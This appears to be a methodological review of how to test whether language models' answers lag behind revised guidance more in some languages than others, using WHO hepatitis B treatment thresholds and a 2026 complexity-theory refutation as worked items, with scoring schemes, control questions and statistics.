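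*Beyond Hallucination* (2026) counts outdated answers, but it compares countries instead of languages. Its sole author, who is based at a school, asked three models matching questions about India and Western countries. On current affairs, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 gave outdated answers to 8% of the Indian questions and none of the Western ones. Other false answers were about equally common for Indian and Western questions (1.7% and 1.6%), so a general weakness on Indian subjects would not explain the difference.

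The test has 500 items across six subjects. If these were spread evenly, 8% would be between three and seven answers. The published summary doesn't give the language of the questions. If they were in English, the result shows that models can lag on Indian facts even when people ask in English.

### Revised guidance tested without a language comparison

A few research teams now test in detail whether AI answers reflect revised advice. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared pages from December 2025 and September 2026 in BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors, and wrote 630 patient cases around recommendations that had changed. The grading software receives the specific change, so it can check whether a model followed the new version.

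Web search improved Gemini models' results by 4.6 points on these cases and by 0.8 points on a general set. This suggests that the models had not learned some of the changes during training, as expected with such recent revisions. In a separate set of 731 cases, the right answer depends on whether the US or the international edition applies. Search also improved results on the international answers by 4.2 points.

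The main results compare editions and regions but not languages. The same is true of ChronoEvo, Zeng and colleagues' test of revised recommendations. COVID-19 advice would suit a test of revised advice across languages, because it changed often and health agencies published it in many languages. But Garg and Fetzer used their COVID-19 claims only in English, and the vaccine study did not separate revised advice from other advice.

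### How a small gap could hide a large lag

There is good evidence that low-resource languages have gaps, especially with open models, and that the gaps are much smaller with recent commercial models. The smaller gaps don't establish that those commercial models have little excess lag.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them on advice that has changed. A model gives the current answer to 40 of those 50 in English but only 10 in Swahili, and does equally well in both languages on the other 950. Its overall score is then 3 percentage points lower in Swahili. That gap is within the range that *HealMed* reports for commercial models, even though the model answers four out of five questions on revised advice wrongly in Swahili.

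Old answer keys could hide the lag completely. Half of the 300 multiple-choice questions in *HealMed* come from collections published in 2019 and 2021. If the advice behind a question changed later and nobody updated the key, a model that had learned the new advice only in English would be marked wrong in English and right in Swahili, so the lag would make its Swahili score look better.

Large gaps are also hard to interpret. Qwen 2.5 scored 59 points lower in Zulu than in English on those questions, but the cause may be its weak grasp of Zulu rather than outdated medical information. To tell the two apart, researchers would need control questions and a count of how often the model chose the superseded answer in each language.

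## Choosing and translating questions for a test of lag

A test of lag needs questions whose recognised answer has changed, matching questions whose answer has not, and versions of both that mean the same thing in every language. Nobody seems to have published such a set, but it would not be hard to build. The hepatitis B revision is a good place to start.

### What each item records

Each item needs a question, the superseded answer, the current answer, the date of the change, the body that made it and the places where it applies. This is a full item for the treatment threshold:

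| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | A 36-year-old man has chronic hepatitis B with a virus level of 3,000 IU/mL. His ALT was 70 units per litre six months ago and is 75 now. A liver scan gives a stiffness of 5 kilopascals. He has no other illness, takes no medicines, and has no family history of liver cancer or cirrhosis. Does WHO currently advise antiviral treatment for him? |
| Superseded answer | Not yet, because his virus level is not above 20,000 IU/mL |
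| Current answer | Yes, because his ALT is persistently raised and his virus level is above 2,000 IU/mL |
| Date of change | 29 March 2024 |
| Body | World Health Organization |
| Where it applies | Wherever WHO's advice is the standard; national guidelines may set another threshold |

Most of the details ensure that only the threshold can change the answer. There are two ALT readings because WHO's *Consolidated guidance on hepatitis B and C prevention, testing, treatment, service delivery* (2026) defines "persistently abnormal" as two values above the limit within 6 to 12 months. Both readings are high because WHO tells clinicians to apply their own laboratory's normal range, and some laboratories might count a reading of 32 as normal.

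The liver scan rules out significant scarring, which would qualify the man for treatment whatever his virus level. An item could use the APRI blood score instead, but its author would have to work it out:

APRI = 100 × (AST ÷ upper limit of normal for AST) ÷ platelet count

AST is another liver enzyme, and the formula uses the platelet count in billions per litre of blood. If the man's AST and the limit are both 40 and his platelet count is 250, his score is 0.4, below the 2024 cut-off of 0.5. If his platelet count is 180, his score is 0.56. He would then qualify because of scarring, and a model could give the right answer without having learned the new threshold.

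The question names WHO but not a year. In a test of lag, including "2024" would give the model a hint that a newer version exists, and patients seldom know the year. Guan and colleagues include the guideline's year in their questions, which suits a test of whether models can match advice to dates.

A seventh field, for the date when someone last confirmed the current answer, is also useful. WHO's handbook, launched on 10 March 2026 (WHO, 2026), still uses the 2,000 IU/mL threshold, so the answer above was current at least until then.

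### Which revisions to include

The best revisions to test are clear reversals, where the old and new answers can't both be right. A change from "not enough information" to a definite finding is a poor choice, because a model that answers cautiously would seem outdated even if it had learned the new finding. Small changes in wording are also poor choices, because graders would disagree about which version an answer matched.

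The date has to be certain too. WHO's handbook collects more than 80 recommendations and good practice statements from 2015 to 2025 and gives the year of many of them. For example, the entry on preventive treatment for pregnant women with high virus levels is dated "2020 (updated 2024)". The handbook also makes clear that WHO's recommendation of preventive treatment for pregnant women in places without laboratory tests is conditional. The 2024 policy brief left the strength of that recommendation unclear.

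An old recommendation can appear in more than one official document. A database entry for WHO's 2015 threshold shows the same text in WHO's consolidated guidelines on HIV, viral hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections. Before fixing a date, a tester should check whether the issuing body repeated the old advice elsewhere and whether it withdrew every copy at the same time.

The revisions should fall on both sides of the tested models' training cutoffs. The table uses GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023.

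| Revision | Date | Kind of change | Before GPT-4o's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO advises treatment for nearly everyone with hepatitis C | 2018 | More people eligible | Yes |
| WHO lowers the hepatitis B threshold | March 2024 | Threshold | No |
| Korean Society for the Study of Obesity redefines obesity | 2024 | Diagnosis | No |
| Spanish cancer societies accept "watch and wait" for some rectal tumours | 2025 | Procedure | No |
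| Researchers refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 2026 | Disproof | No |

WHO's *Hepatitis* page gives the date of the hepatitis C change and lists pregnant women as the only exception to the 2018 advice. To write the superseded answer, a tester would still need the exact wording of the 2016 edition. The list also has too few older revisions, which TempoMed-Bench and MedChangeQA could supply.

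Questions about revisions made after the cutoff show how easy the current answer is to guess, because in a closed-book test the model can't have read those revisions. If GPT-4o often gave the current answer to questions about 2025 revisions, either the wording gave it away or the evidence behind the change was already in circulation before the cutoff, as it was for rectal tumours.

Different kinds of change matter because models may handle them differently. ChronoEvo's 12 categories offer a ready list.

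### A revision outside medicine

Few other fields have guideline bodies, but computer science has recently had an unusually clear reversal on a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition gives a required value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work.

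Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm that solves 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Cleverer algorithms could lower *c* but, if the hypothesis held, never to zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it was true.

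OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its algorithm takes time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* approaches zero as *n* grows. For any proposed *c*, the exponent therefore falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later and gave a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean.

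The item's question could be "What is known about whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true?" The superseded answer is "Nobody has proved or disproved it, but most computer scientists assume that it is true", and the current answer is "It is false." No official body declared the change, so the "body" field has to name the published proofs.

The question should be only about the hypothesis itself because, as Fortnow points out, results that relied on it are not necessarily false now. For example, the refutation removed the support for the claim that finding a group of *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n* points takes roughly n^k steps, but it did not disprove that claim. It also did not make 3-SAT easy in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound only does exhaustive search on any input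 with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. An answer that describes 3-SAT as still hard to solve is therefore not out of date.

This item has two advantages over a medical one. The answer is the same in every country, so a difference between Hindi and English can't reflect local guidance. The change is also recent enough that testers can follow it from the beginning, as developers release models trained on later text. Swahili probably has very little text about the hypothesis, old or new, so the item would mostly show how well the news carries over from English. It would show less about the effect of old local pages, which is the greater worry for hepatitis B.

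### Control questions

A test of lag needs control questions, whose answers have never changed, to distinguish lag from general weakness in a language. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives the current answer to 80% of revised questions in English and 50% in Hindi. If it scores 95% in English and 65% in Hindi on the controls, the gap is 30 points on both sets, and the model is simply weaker in Hindi. If it scores 95% and 90% on the controls, general weakness accounts for only about 5 of the 30 points on the revised questions.

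A control should match its item in topic, age and difficulty. For the hepatitis B item, changing one number produces two close matches:

| Virus level (IU/mL) | Answer under the 2015 advice | Answer under the 2024 advice | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Not yet | Not yet | Control |
| 3,000 | Not yet | Treat | Revised item |
| 30,000 | Treat | Treat | Control |

A model that uses the old threshold would answer "not yet, not yet, treat", and one that uses the new threshold would answer "not yet, treat, treat". A model that approves treatment regardless of the numbers would get the revised item right but the first control wrong. The upper control is about as difficult as the revised item, since 30,000 exceeds the old threshold by the same proportion as 3,000 exceeds the new one. The man's age also matters, because the 2015 advice applied to people over 30 "in particular", and the old answer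 for a 25-year-old would be less certain.

These controls test the same rule as the item, so a tester should add one on a different rule, such as the choice of first drug. The virus level at which pregnant women should have preventive treatment may not be a suitable control, because the handbook marks that recommendation "updated 2024", which indicates that part of it has changed.

No control can match a revised item perfectly in age. Advice unchanged since 2015 has had over a decade to spread, while the new threshold has had less than three years. A model might therefore pass the control and fail the item because its training data included too little recent text, whether or not it learned the old threshold. Testing advice that was new in 2024 and replaced nothing would help to separate these causes. If a model gives that advice correctly in Hindi but still gives the old threshold, a lack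 of recent text is a less likely explanation.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the obvious control is whether P equals NP, a more famous question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. It was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). This control would catch a model that calls every old conjecture settled, but a model that calls every conjecture open would pass, and its answer on the revised item would then look outdated. A second control could ask whether the strong version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, which it does regardless of the refutation.

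Other conjectures are risky choices. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes how OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in one night in October. One solution proved the unique games conjecture, which would have seemed a safe control the day before. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old text that calls two conjectures about running times "widely believed", but introduces the text as dated. A tester should confirm the status of any such conjecture on the day of the test.

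### Sorting questions by how often their answers change

Software can help find controls among thousands of candidate questions. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from real users of an AI assistant. Linguists labelled each question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if it can change. A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.91 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.64. The classifier scored 0.90 in Chinese, its weakest language, and 0.91 in English.

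A good control question has an answer that could have changed but didn't, so the evergreen group is a poor source of controls. A question such as "Which organ does hepatitis B infect?" has the same answer in every textbook, so a model might get it right in Hindi but do poorly on any treatment threshold, old or new. The classifier is more useful for discarding questions whose answers are too stable.

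Finer categories allow closer matching. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from within an hour to never. They also marked 1,121 questions whose rate of change varies. Questions about COVID-19 treatment would belong in this group, because the advice changed far more often in 2021 than most guidelines do. A control for a COVID-19 item should come from a similarly unsettled subject.

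Llama 3.3 assigned the classes, which are only approximate. In a sample of 240 questions, human judgements matched the model's class 76% of the time, or 81% when a neighbouring class counted as a match. Neither collection is medical. Both predict how likely an answer is to change, and whether it did change can only be checked by comparing successive editions of a guideline.

### Whether medical answers should be the same in every language

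Most multilingual medical tests assume that the right answer doesn't depend on the language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments for and against this assumption.

The case for consistent answers across languages is that doctors everywhere draw on the same research, and a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks. A wrong answer can also be dangerous, so testers treat any departure from a well-checked English answer as an error. Language is also a poor guide to location, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

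The case for adapting questions to each country is that guidelines reflect money, equipment and local priorities as well as evidence. The American guideline decides who needs treatment for osteoporosis by combining bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables in addition to bone density, age and gender. A test based on one country's rules can mark good advice from another as wrong. Bui and colleagues cite a chatbot for women in India that lost marks because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

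They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. Among medical respondents, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency. Only the German figure differed significantly from an even split. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Language models asked to answer as medical professionals chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% of real medical professionals, so a tester can't use them in place of doctors when setting the rules.

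The survey records opinions, and Bui and colleagues found no study of which approach serves patients better. The survey also offered only two options, both about language. Much of the disagreement disappears if the question says where the patient lives. A question about a patient in Kenya should then get the same answer in English and Swahili, and that answer should follow Kenyan guidance. Ministries set treatment thresholds for countries, not languages, so for thresholds it matters little whether a language carries its own ideas about health, as some supporters of adaptation would object. WHO also expects local variation, and describes its handbook as adaptable to different health systems.

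This leads to a scoring rule for revisions that some countries haven't adopted:

| What the question names | National guidance | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Any | WHO's current answer is correct |
| A country | Has adopted the change | The new answer is correct, and lag runs from the date of national adoption |
| A country | Keeps the old advice | The old answer is correct and does not count as stale |
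| Neither | Differs between countries | Report separately, outside the main score |

The last row covers what most patients would type, so a tester should keep those questions. But a Swahili answer of "not yet" could reflect either lag or a reasonable guess about the patient's country, so the main comparison between languages should use questions that name WHO, or that name the same country in every language.

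### Translating the questions

Machine translation followed by a spot check may be enough for simple questions in widely used languages. Pletenev and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their set, then had native or advanced speakers check 100 questions. The checkers found no errors in English, Hebrew, German or Arabic and two minor ones in Chinese. Even when a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or 38 of the 1,270 questions the team kept for testing.

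Translation errors matter more in a test of lag, because the old and new answers may differ by only one word or number. Native speakers with medical training should therefore check every item, including both answers. Researchers can test a translation by giving a reviewer the translated question and both versions of the guideline, without the answer key, and asking for the answer under each version. If the reviewer's answers differ from the key, the translation has probably changed the question.

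Some terms may have no settled equivalent in the target language. If Swahili-speaking doctors use several expressions for fibrosis, or use the English word, the translator should record the alternatives and choose one before the test begins. A short definition in the question helps. The question can sometimes use a measurement instead of the term, as the hepatitis B item does with the liver scan.

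Adding the English term in brackets makes a question clearer but may also make it easier, since a shared term could help a model use what it learned in English. Many Hindi-speaking computer scientists probably know the "Exponential Time Hypothesis" by its English name, so a tester could ask the question with and without that name. If a model gives the current answer only when the English name is present, it has learned of the refutation but doesn't connect it with the Hindi wording.

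Questions written in a language sound more like what its speakers would ask, but they may differ from the English ones in content and difficulty. That problem weakened the vaccine comparison in English, Spanish and Chinese. Translated questions keep the same content but can sound unnatural, and test makers often keep the original country's answers. Bui and colleagues describe two tests that extend a Spanish medical exam to four languages and use the Spanish physicians' answers in every language.

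As a compromise, ophthalmologists wrote the questions for an eye-care test called Multi-OphthaLingua in parallel in seven languages, each working in their native one, and tried to keep them neutral between regions. For a test of lag, clinicians could work the same way, starting from the facts in an item's fields instead of an English sentence. The Hindi and Swahili writers would each get the patient's age, test results and medical history, and write the question as a patient or doctor would ask it.

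## Scoring lag by language and keeping the test current

Marking each answer only as right or wrong would hide lag, because a superseded answer and an invented one would count the same. A tester can avoid this by sorting answers into five categories and comparing how often answers in each language are superseded, as well as how often they are current.

### Five kinds of answer

The table applies the categories to the hepatitis B question about a man with a virus level of 3,000 IU/mL and persistently raised ALT.

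| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Current | Yes, because his virus level is above 2,000 |
| Superseded | Not yet, because his virus level is below 20,000 |
| Other wrong | Not yet, because treatment starts at 50,000 |
| Mixed | Treatment can start at either 2,000 or 20,000 |
| Declined | I can't say, so please ask a doctor |

A bare "not yet" could be superseded or simply wrong, so the question should ask for a reason.

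*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) further divides outdated answers by whether they were still correct at the model's training cutoff. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from then until 2023, and C since. In 2026, someone asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who coaches the team. If the model names B, its answer was correct at the cutoff ("obsolete-current"). If it names A, its answer was already out of date by then ("stale recall"). If it names D, who never had the job, the answer is invented ("confabulation").

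GPT-4o's training text ends before the 2024 hepatitis B revision, so the revision can't explain a difference between the model's English and Swahili answers. It could explain such a difference in a model trained on text up to 2025.

An answer that matches nothing on record may still have a real basis. Elbadry and colleagues warn that their records may be incomplete or miss an alternative name, and a Swahili answer with an unfamiliar threshold might come from a national guideline. With open models, a tester can also examine the model's internal numbers. The team trained a simple classifier on these numbers from six models to separate stale recall from confabulation, and it scored 0.89 to 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. The facts were about who held a post or owned a company, so nobody knows how well this would work for treatment advice.

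A test in Vietnamese shows that mixed answers can change a result completely. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, mostly by merging them. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models questions such as which province a given place is in. The test isn't medical and has no English version for comparison, but it may be the closest existing test of superseded answers in a language other than English.

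Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers but gave it alone in only 2%. Most often it gave the old province and then added that the province had changed. The model would therefore be rated almost entirely outdated under strict scoring and mostly current under lenient scoring. Phan and Nguyen read a sample of answers that named the old province first and judged that about a third ended up giving the new one. A grader should therefore score the advice an answer ends up giving. For example, "WHO lowered the threshold from 20,000 to 2,000" is a current answer, although it contains both numbers.

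Declining to answer lowers a model's rate of outdated answers, as it did for GPT-4o in TempoMed-Bench, and models may decline more often in some languages than in others. Reporting the outdated share both of all responses and of only those that give advice would reveal this effect.

### Open answers as well as multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score in any language, but they can make a model look more up to date than its users would find it. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduced evolveQA, an English test built from dated notices about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from WHO's reports on disease outbreaks. The 12 models chose the right option for 53 to 76% of questions about changing facts, but when they had to write the answer themselves, they got only 12 to 51% right. When a model wrote an outdated answer, it still picked the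 current option 32 to 45% of the time, depending on the subject. Some of those picks were lucky guesses, but the others suggest that the model had learned the new fact and didn't produce it without seeing the options.

The question format also affects the gap between changing and static facts. On the WHO reports, GPT-5-mini scored 21 points lower on changing facts than on static ones in written answers, but only 13 points lower on multiple choice. The gap between English and Swahili could depend on the format too, so a test should use both formats. If Swahili trails English on written answers but not on multiple choice, the model can probably pick out the current advice in Swahili but can't recall or express it.

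A test for lag has to include the superseded answer among its options. Nakshatri and colleagues found that, in two of the three subjects, GPT-4.1-mini was about 15% less accurate on questions that offered an outdated fact as an option than on the whole set.

### Turning scores into months

To measure lag with a single model, a tester needs revisions of many different ages. Guan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the year of the guideline in English, and the same plot for each language would give a lag. The usual curve for a share that rises from near zero towards one is the logistic:

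ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βa

Here p is the share of questions to which the model gives the current answer, and a is the revision's age in months on the day of the test. The constants α and β set the curve's position and steepness, and the tester fits them separately for each language. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the age at that point is:

lag = −α / β

Suppose the fit gives α = −0.9 and β = 0.06 in English, and α = −1.6 and β = 0.04 in Swahili. The lag is 15 months in English and 40 in Swahili, so the excess lag, the difference between them, is 25 months. Measuring age at the model's cutoff instead of on the test date would shorten both lags equally, so the excess lag would not change.

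Some curves never reach half. If the oldest revision in the test is ten years old and the Swahili curve is still below half at that age, the tester should report the lag as "more than 120 months" and not extend the curve beyond the data. With an English lag of 15 months, the excess lag is then "more than 105 months". If neither language reaches half, the tester cannot report an excess lag but can still give the share of current and superseded answers at fixed ages, such as one, two and five years. The same applies if a curve is flat or falls with age, because dividing by a β near or below zero gives a meaningless number. If a curve is already above half for the newest revisions, the lag is shorter than the age of those revisions.

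If a model is so weak in Swahili that it levels off at 45% even on control questions, its lag on revised questions will appear to have no end. Plotting the controls on the same chart shows whether this has happened. Guessing makes lags measured with multiple-choice questions come out too short, unless the curve allows for it. With four options per question, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 50%.

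### An example where accuracy is not enough

Most tests will have too few revisions to fit a curve and will compare overall scores instead. In this invented example, a model answers 400 revised questions and 400 controls in each language:

| Questions | Correct in English | Correct in Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Control | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

The model scores 12 points lower in Swahili even on questions where the consensus has not changed. Subtracting that from the 25-point gap on revised questions leaves an excess gap of 13 points.

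If the four cells are independent, each adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the excess gap, where p is the share correct and n the number of questions:

standard error = √((0.16 + 0.2475 + 0.0736 + 0.16) / 400) ≈ 0.040

The standard error is 4 points, so the 95% interval for the excess gap runs from about 5 to 21 points. With 100 questions per cell, the standard error is 8 points and the interval runs from −3 to 29, which includes zero.

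The cells aren't quite independent, since the same questions appear in both languages. Suppose the model gets 120 of the revised questions right only in English and 20 only in Swahili, and for the controls the numbers are 60 and 12. Accounting for this pairing lowers the standard error from 4.0 to about 3.4 points. But several questions may come from the same guideline, and a model that missed one of its revisions may have missed them all. Phan and Nguyen faced the same problem with places in the same province and estimated that it roughly doubled the variance. Doubling the variance here would raise the original standard error to 5.7 points.

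Answers can also vary between runs. In three runs of the Vietnamese test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers to plain questions fell into the same category every time for only 56% of the places. Asking each question several times would show how much of a gap comes from this variation.

A larger problem is that the excess gap nearly disappears when the scores are converted to odds. On revised questions, the English score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a correct answer, and the Swahili score of 55% means odds of about 1.2 to 1, so the odds are 3.3 times as high in English. On the controls, the odds are 11.5 to 1 in English and 4 to 1 in Swahili, a ratio of 2.9. The two ratios are almost equal, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.1, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.9.

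The subtraction assumes that weak Swahili lowers a model's score by the same number of points on every set of questions, while the odds calculation assumes that it divides the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The two methods give different results here because the revised questions were harder even in English. Accuracy figures alone can't show which assumption is right, so they can't settle whether this model's Swahili answers lag behind its English ones.

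The stale-answer rate can. The table shows two ways in which the model could have reached the same 55%:

| Answers to revised questions | English | Swahili, mostly lag | Swahili, mostly general weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Superseded | 10% | 33% | 12% |
| Other wrong | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Mixed | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Declined | 3% | 4% | 11% |

When the cause is lag, the stale-answer rate is 23 points higher in Swahili than in English, with a standard error of about 3 points. When the cause is general weakness in Swahili, the rate is only 2 points higher, which could easily be chance, and the additional errors are scattered. A tester can make the comparison stricter by giving each control question a decoy, a plausible answer that was never official. If the model also chooses the decoys far more often in Swahili, its stale answers may reflect a general tendency to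 choose plausible wrong answers in that language.

### Finding the step that fails

Even a clear excess of superseded answers doesn't reveal its cause. Asking the same question in four ways narrows it down:

| English, closed-book | Swahili, closed-book | Swahili, guideline supplied | Swahili, with search | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Current | Current | The model hasn't learned the revision, or doesn't use it |
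| Current | Old | Current | Current | The revision doesn't carry over from English |
| Current | Old | Old | Old | The model can't apply the guideline when it answers in Swahili |
| Current | Current | Current | Old | The search finds an old page |

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) used a similar sequence for 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules, which the government amends often. Nine models answered closed-book, with the right documents supplied, and with retrieval. The models tended to favor their own confident answers over the official text. In a harder task, the input included a misleading claim based on the wrong version of a rule, and the best score was 26.7%. An old answer given with the guideline supplied therefore doesn't prove that the model misread it. Asking the model to quote the threshold from the document would help show whether it misread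 the text or read it correctly and still gave the old answer. Supplying a checked Swahili translation would show whether the English text was the obstacle.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tried the first two steps, asking in English and in the other language, on a large scale. It collected more than 220,000 exam-style questions in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. If a model fails both versions of a question, that suggests it never learned the fact, while failing only one suggests that it learned the fact but can't retrieve it in that language.

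The 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. In a test of lag, a model that gets a question wrong in both languages may have out-of-date medical knowledge, but the question doesn't count towards excess lag.

On questions tied to a region, all four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. Errors in the machine translations could account for some of the commercial models' higher scores in the original language. Still, if a question is about Kenya's own guideline, a tester shouldn't assume that the model will do best in English.

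Romanou and colleagues also separate language difficulty from missing knowledge. They take the questions that a model gets right in English and find the share it gets wrong in the original language, once for regional questions and once for questions with no regional content, such as mathematics. The difference is:

Δ = D(regional) − D(no regional content)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the two shares are 57.5% and 54.2%, so Δ is 3.3 points. Δ is at most 5.8 points across all 24 model versions in this comparison. General difficulty with the language therefore explains most of these failures.

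A test of lag replaces the regional questions with revised ones and the other questions with controls. In the invented example, the model got 320 revised questions right in English and missed 120 of those in Swahili, or 37.5%. It missed 60 of 368 controls, or 16.3%, so Δ is 21 points. Earlier calculations from the same data gave 13 points and an odds ratio close to 1, and this disagreement is another reason to count superseded answers directly.

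Before blaming poor transfer, a tester should check whether the model has learned the revision in Swahili but doesn't use it by default. In the Vietnamese test, 20 of the 67 models knew about the reform, meaning they got at least half the answers right when the question mentioned it. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month and year, six of the 20 got every answer right. Some of the plain questions named districts that no longer exist, so a model could reasonably have read them as questions about the old map. The hepatitis B question has no such clue to an earlier period.

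Adding a date to the Swahili question is an easy extra check, but the controls need the same date. In the Vietnamese test, adding a date lowered two models' accuracy by about 20 points on places whose province hadn't changed. Naming the revision is riskier. MiniMax-M3, which hadn't qualified as knowing about the reform, went from 0 to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing a likely merger. A date in a chatbot's hidden instructions had less effect than one in the question. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers.

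The English check also helps identify facts that a model lacks altogether. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki and colleagues counted a fact as new to a model only if it dated from after the model's stated cutoff and the model got it wrong in both English and the source language. By that standard, 43% of nearly 12,000 questions were new to GPT-4o and 8% were new to GPT-5.5.

### Checking each model's training cutoff

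Sorting revisions into those before and after a model's cutoff requires the right date, and the dates developers state can be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimates the cutoff from a model's answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. It scores each answer from 0 to 2, then uses an algorithm to divide the timeline wherever the average score changes sharply. The algorithm applies a penalty for each division so that it ignores small fluctuations.

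OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its score dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. The model's own output put its cutoff at September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The later drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, while the earlier one suggests that the training text covered the last two years before that cutoff less fully. A revision from March 2024 would fall in that less-covered period, so describing it only as "before the cutoff" would overstate the chance that the model learned it.

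A model can also appear to have an earlier cutoff than it does if its developer trained it to refuse questions about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around the end of 2024.

All the listed news sources are British or American, so the method dates a model's knowledge of English-language news. The same test with questions from Swahili news sites could show whether a model's Swahili knowledge ends earlier than its English knowledge. It would also help distinguish a general shortage of recent Swahili text from a failure to learn medical revisions.

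### Old answer keys, leaked questions and outdated judges

Answer keys age too. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers no longer matched the ones their software found online. For example, one key still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. The software was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked, so some of these mismatches are its own errors. The team also measured how often an old key penalises a model for being up to date:

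misleading rate = answers that match current facts but not the key / all time-sensitive questions

For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was between 17% and 24% on the five tests.

An outdated answer key can make the lagging language look better, as with the older exam questions in *HealMed*. With a key from before the revisions, the model in the "mostly lag" column above would score 10% in English and 33% in Swahili.

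Zheng and colleagues point out that updating the answer key regularly is costly and makes it harder to compare models with different cutoffs. Dated versions help with the comparison. Phan and Nguyen fix their answers to 1 July 2025 and plan to leave released versions unchanged when they publish new ones. Further administrative changes in 2026 already mean that the answers to four of their 7,995 questions are correct only for the original date. If two versions of a medical test share a core of questions, testers can compare models across them.

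Software can do part of the updating. *EvoWiki* (2025) describes a test that automatically sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted ones over time. A person still has to read a revised guideline, because a change in one condition can alter some answers but not others.

Publishing the questions can shorten the lag they measure. Each item states the old advice, the new advice and the date of the change, so a model that trains on it learns the answers. The effect could be greatest in languages with little text. In the earlier illustration with two competing thresholds, 26 extra Swahili mentions were enough to put the new one ahead, and copies of a public test could supply that many. Keeping some revisions private and comparing scores on the public and private sets would reveal a leak, provided the two sets are about equally difficult. Adding new revisions to each version of the test also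 helps.

A language model that grades the answers may be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, although their test shows that its knowledge drops sharply after July 2024 and many of the questions are about later events. Its scores still agreed well with those of two human graders, because it was given the right answer and only had to compare. Nakshatri and colleagues also gave their judge the earlier answers, so that it could label a response as outdated, and found the judge about 96% accurate.

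Both checks used English answers. A judge that is weaker in Swahili might fall back on the advice it learned in training, or confuse fibrosis with cirrhosis, and so create a lag in the scores that isn't in the answers. To test for this, Swahili-speaking clinicians can write current and superseded answers to each question and see whether the judge labels them as accurately in Swahili as in English. They can also swap the two answers in the key, which will reverse the judge's labels unless it relies on its own medical knowledge instead of the key.
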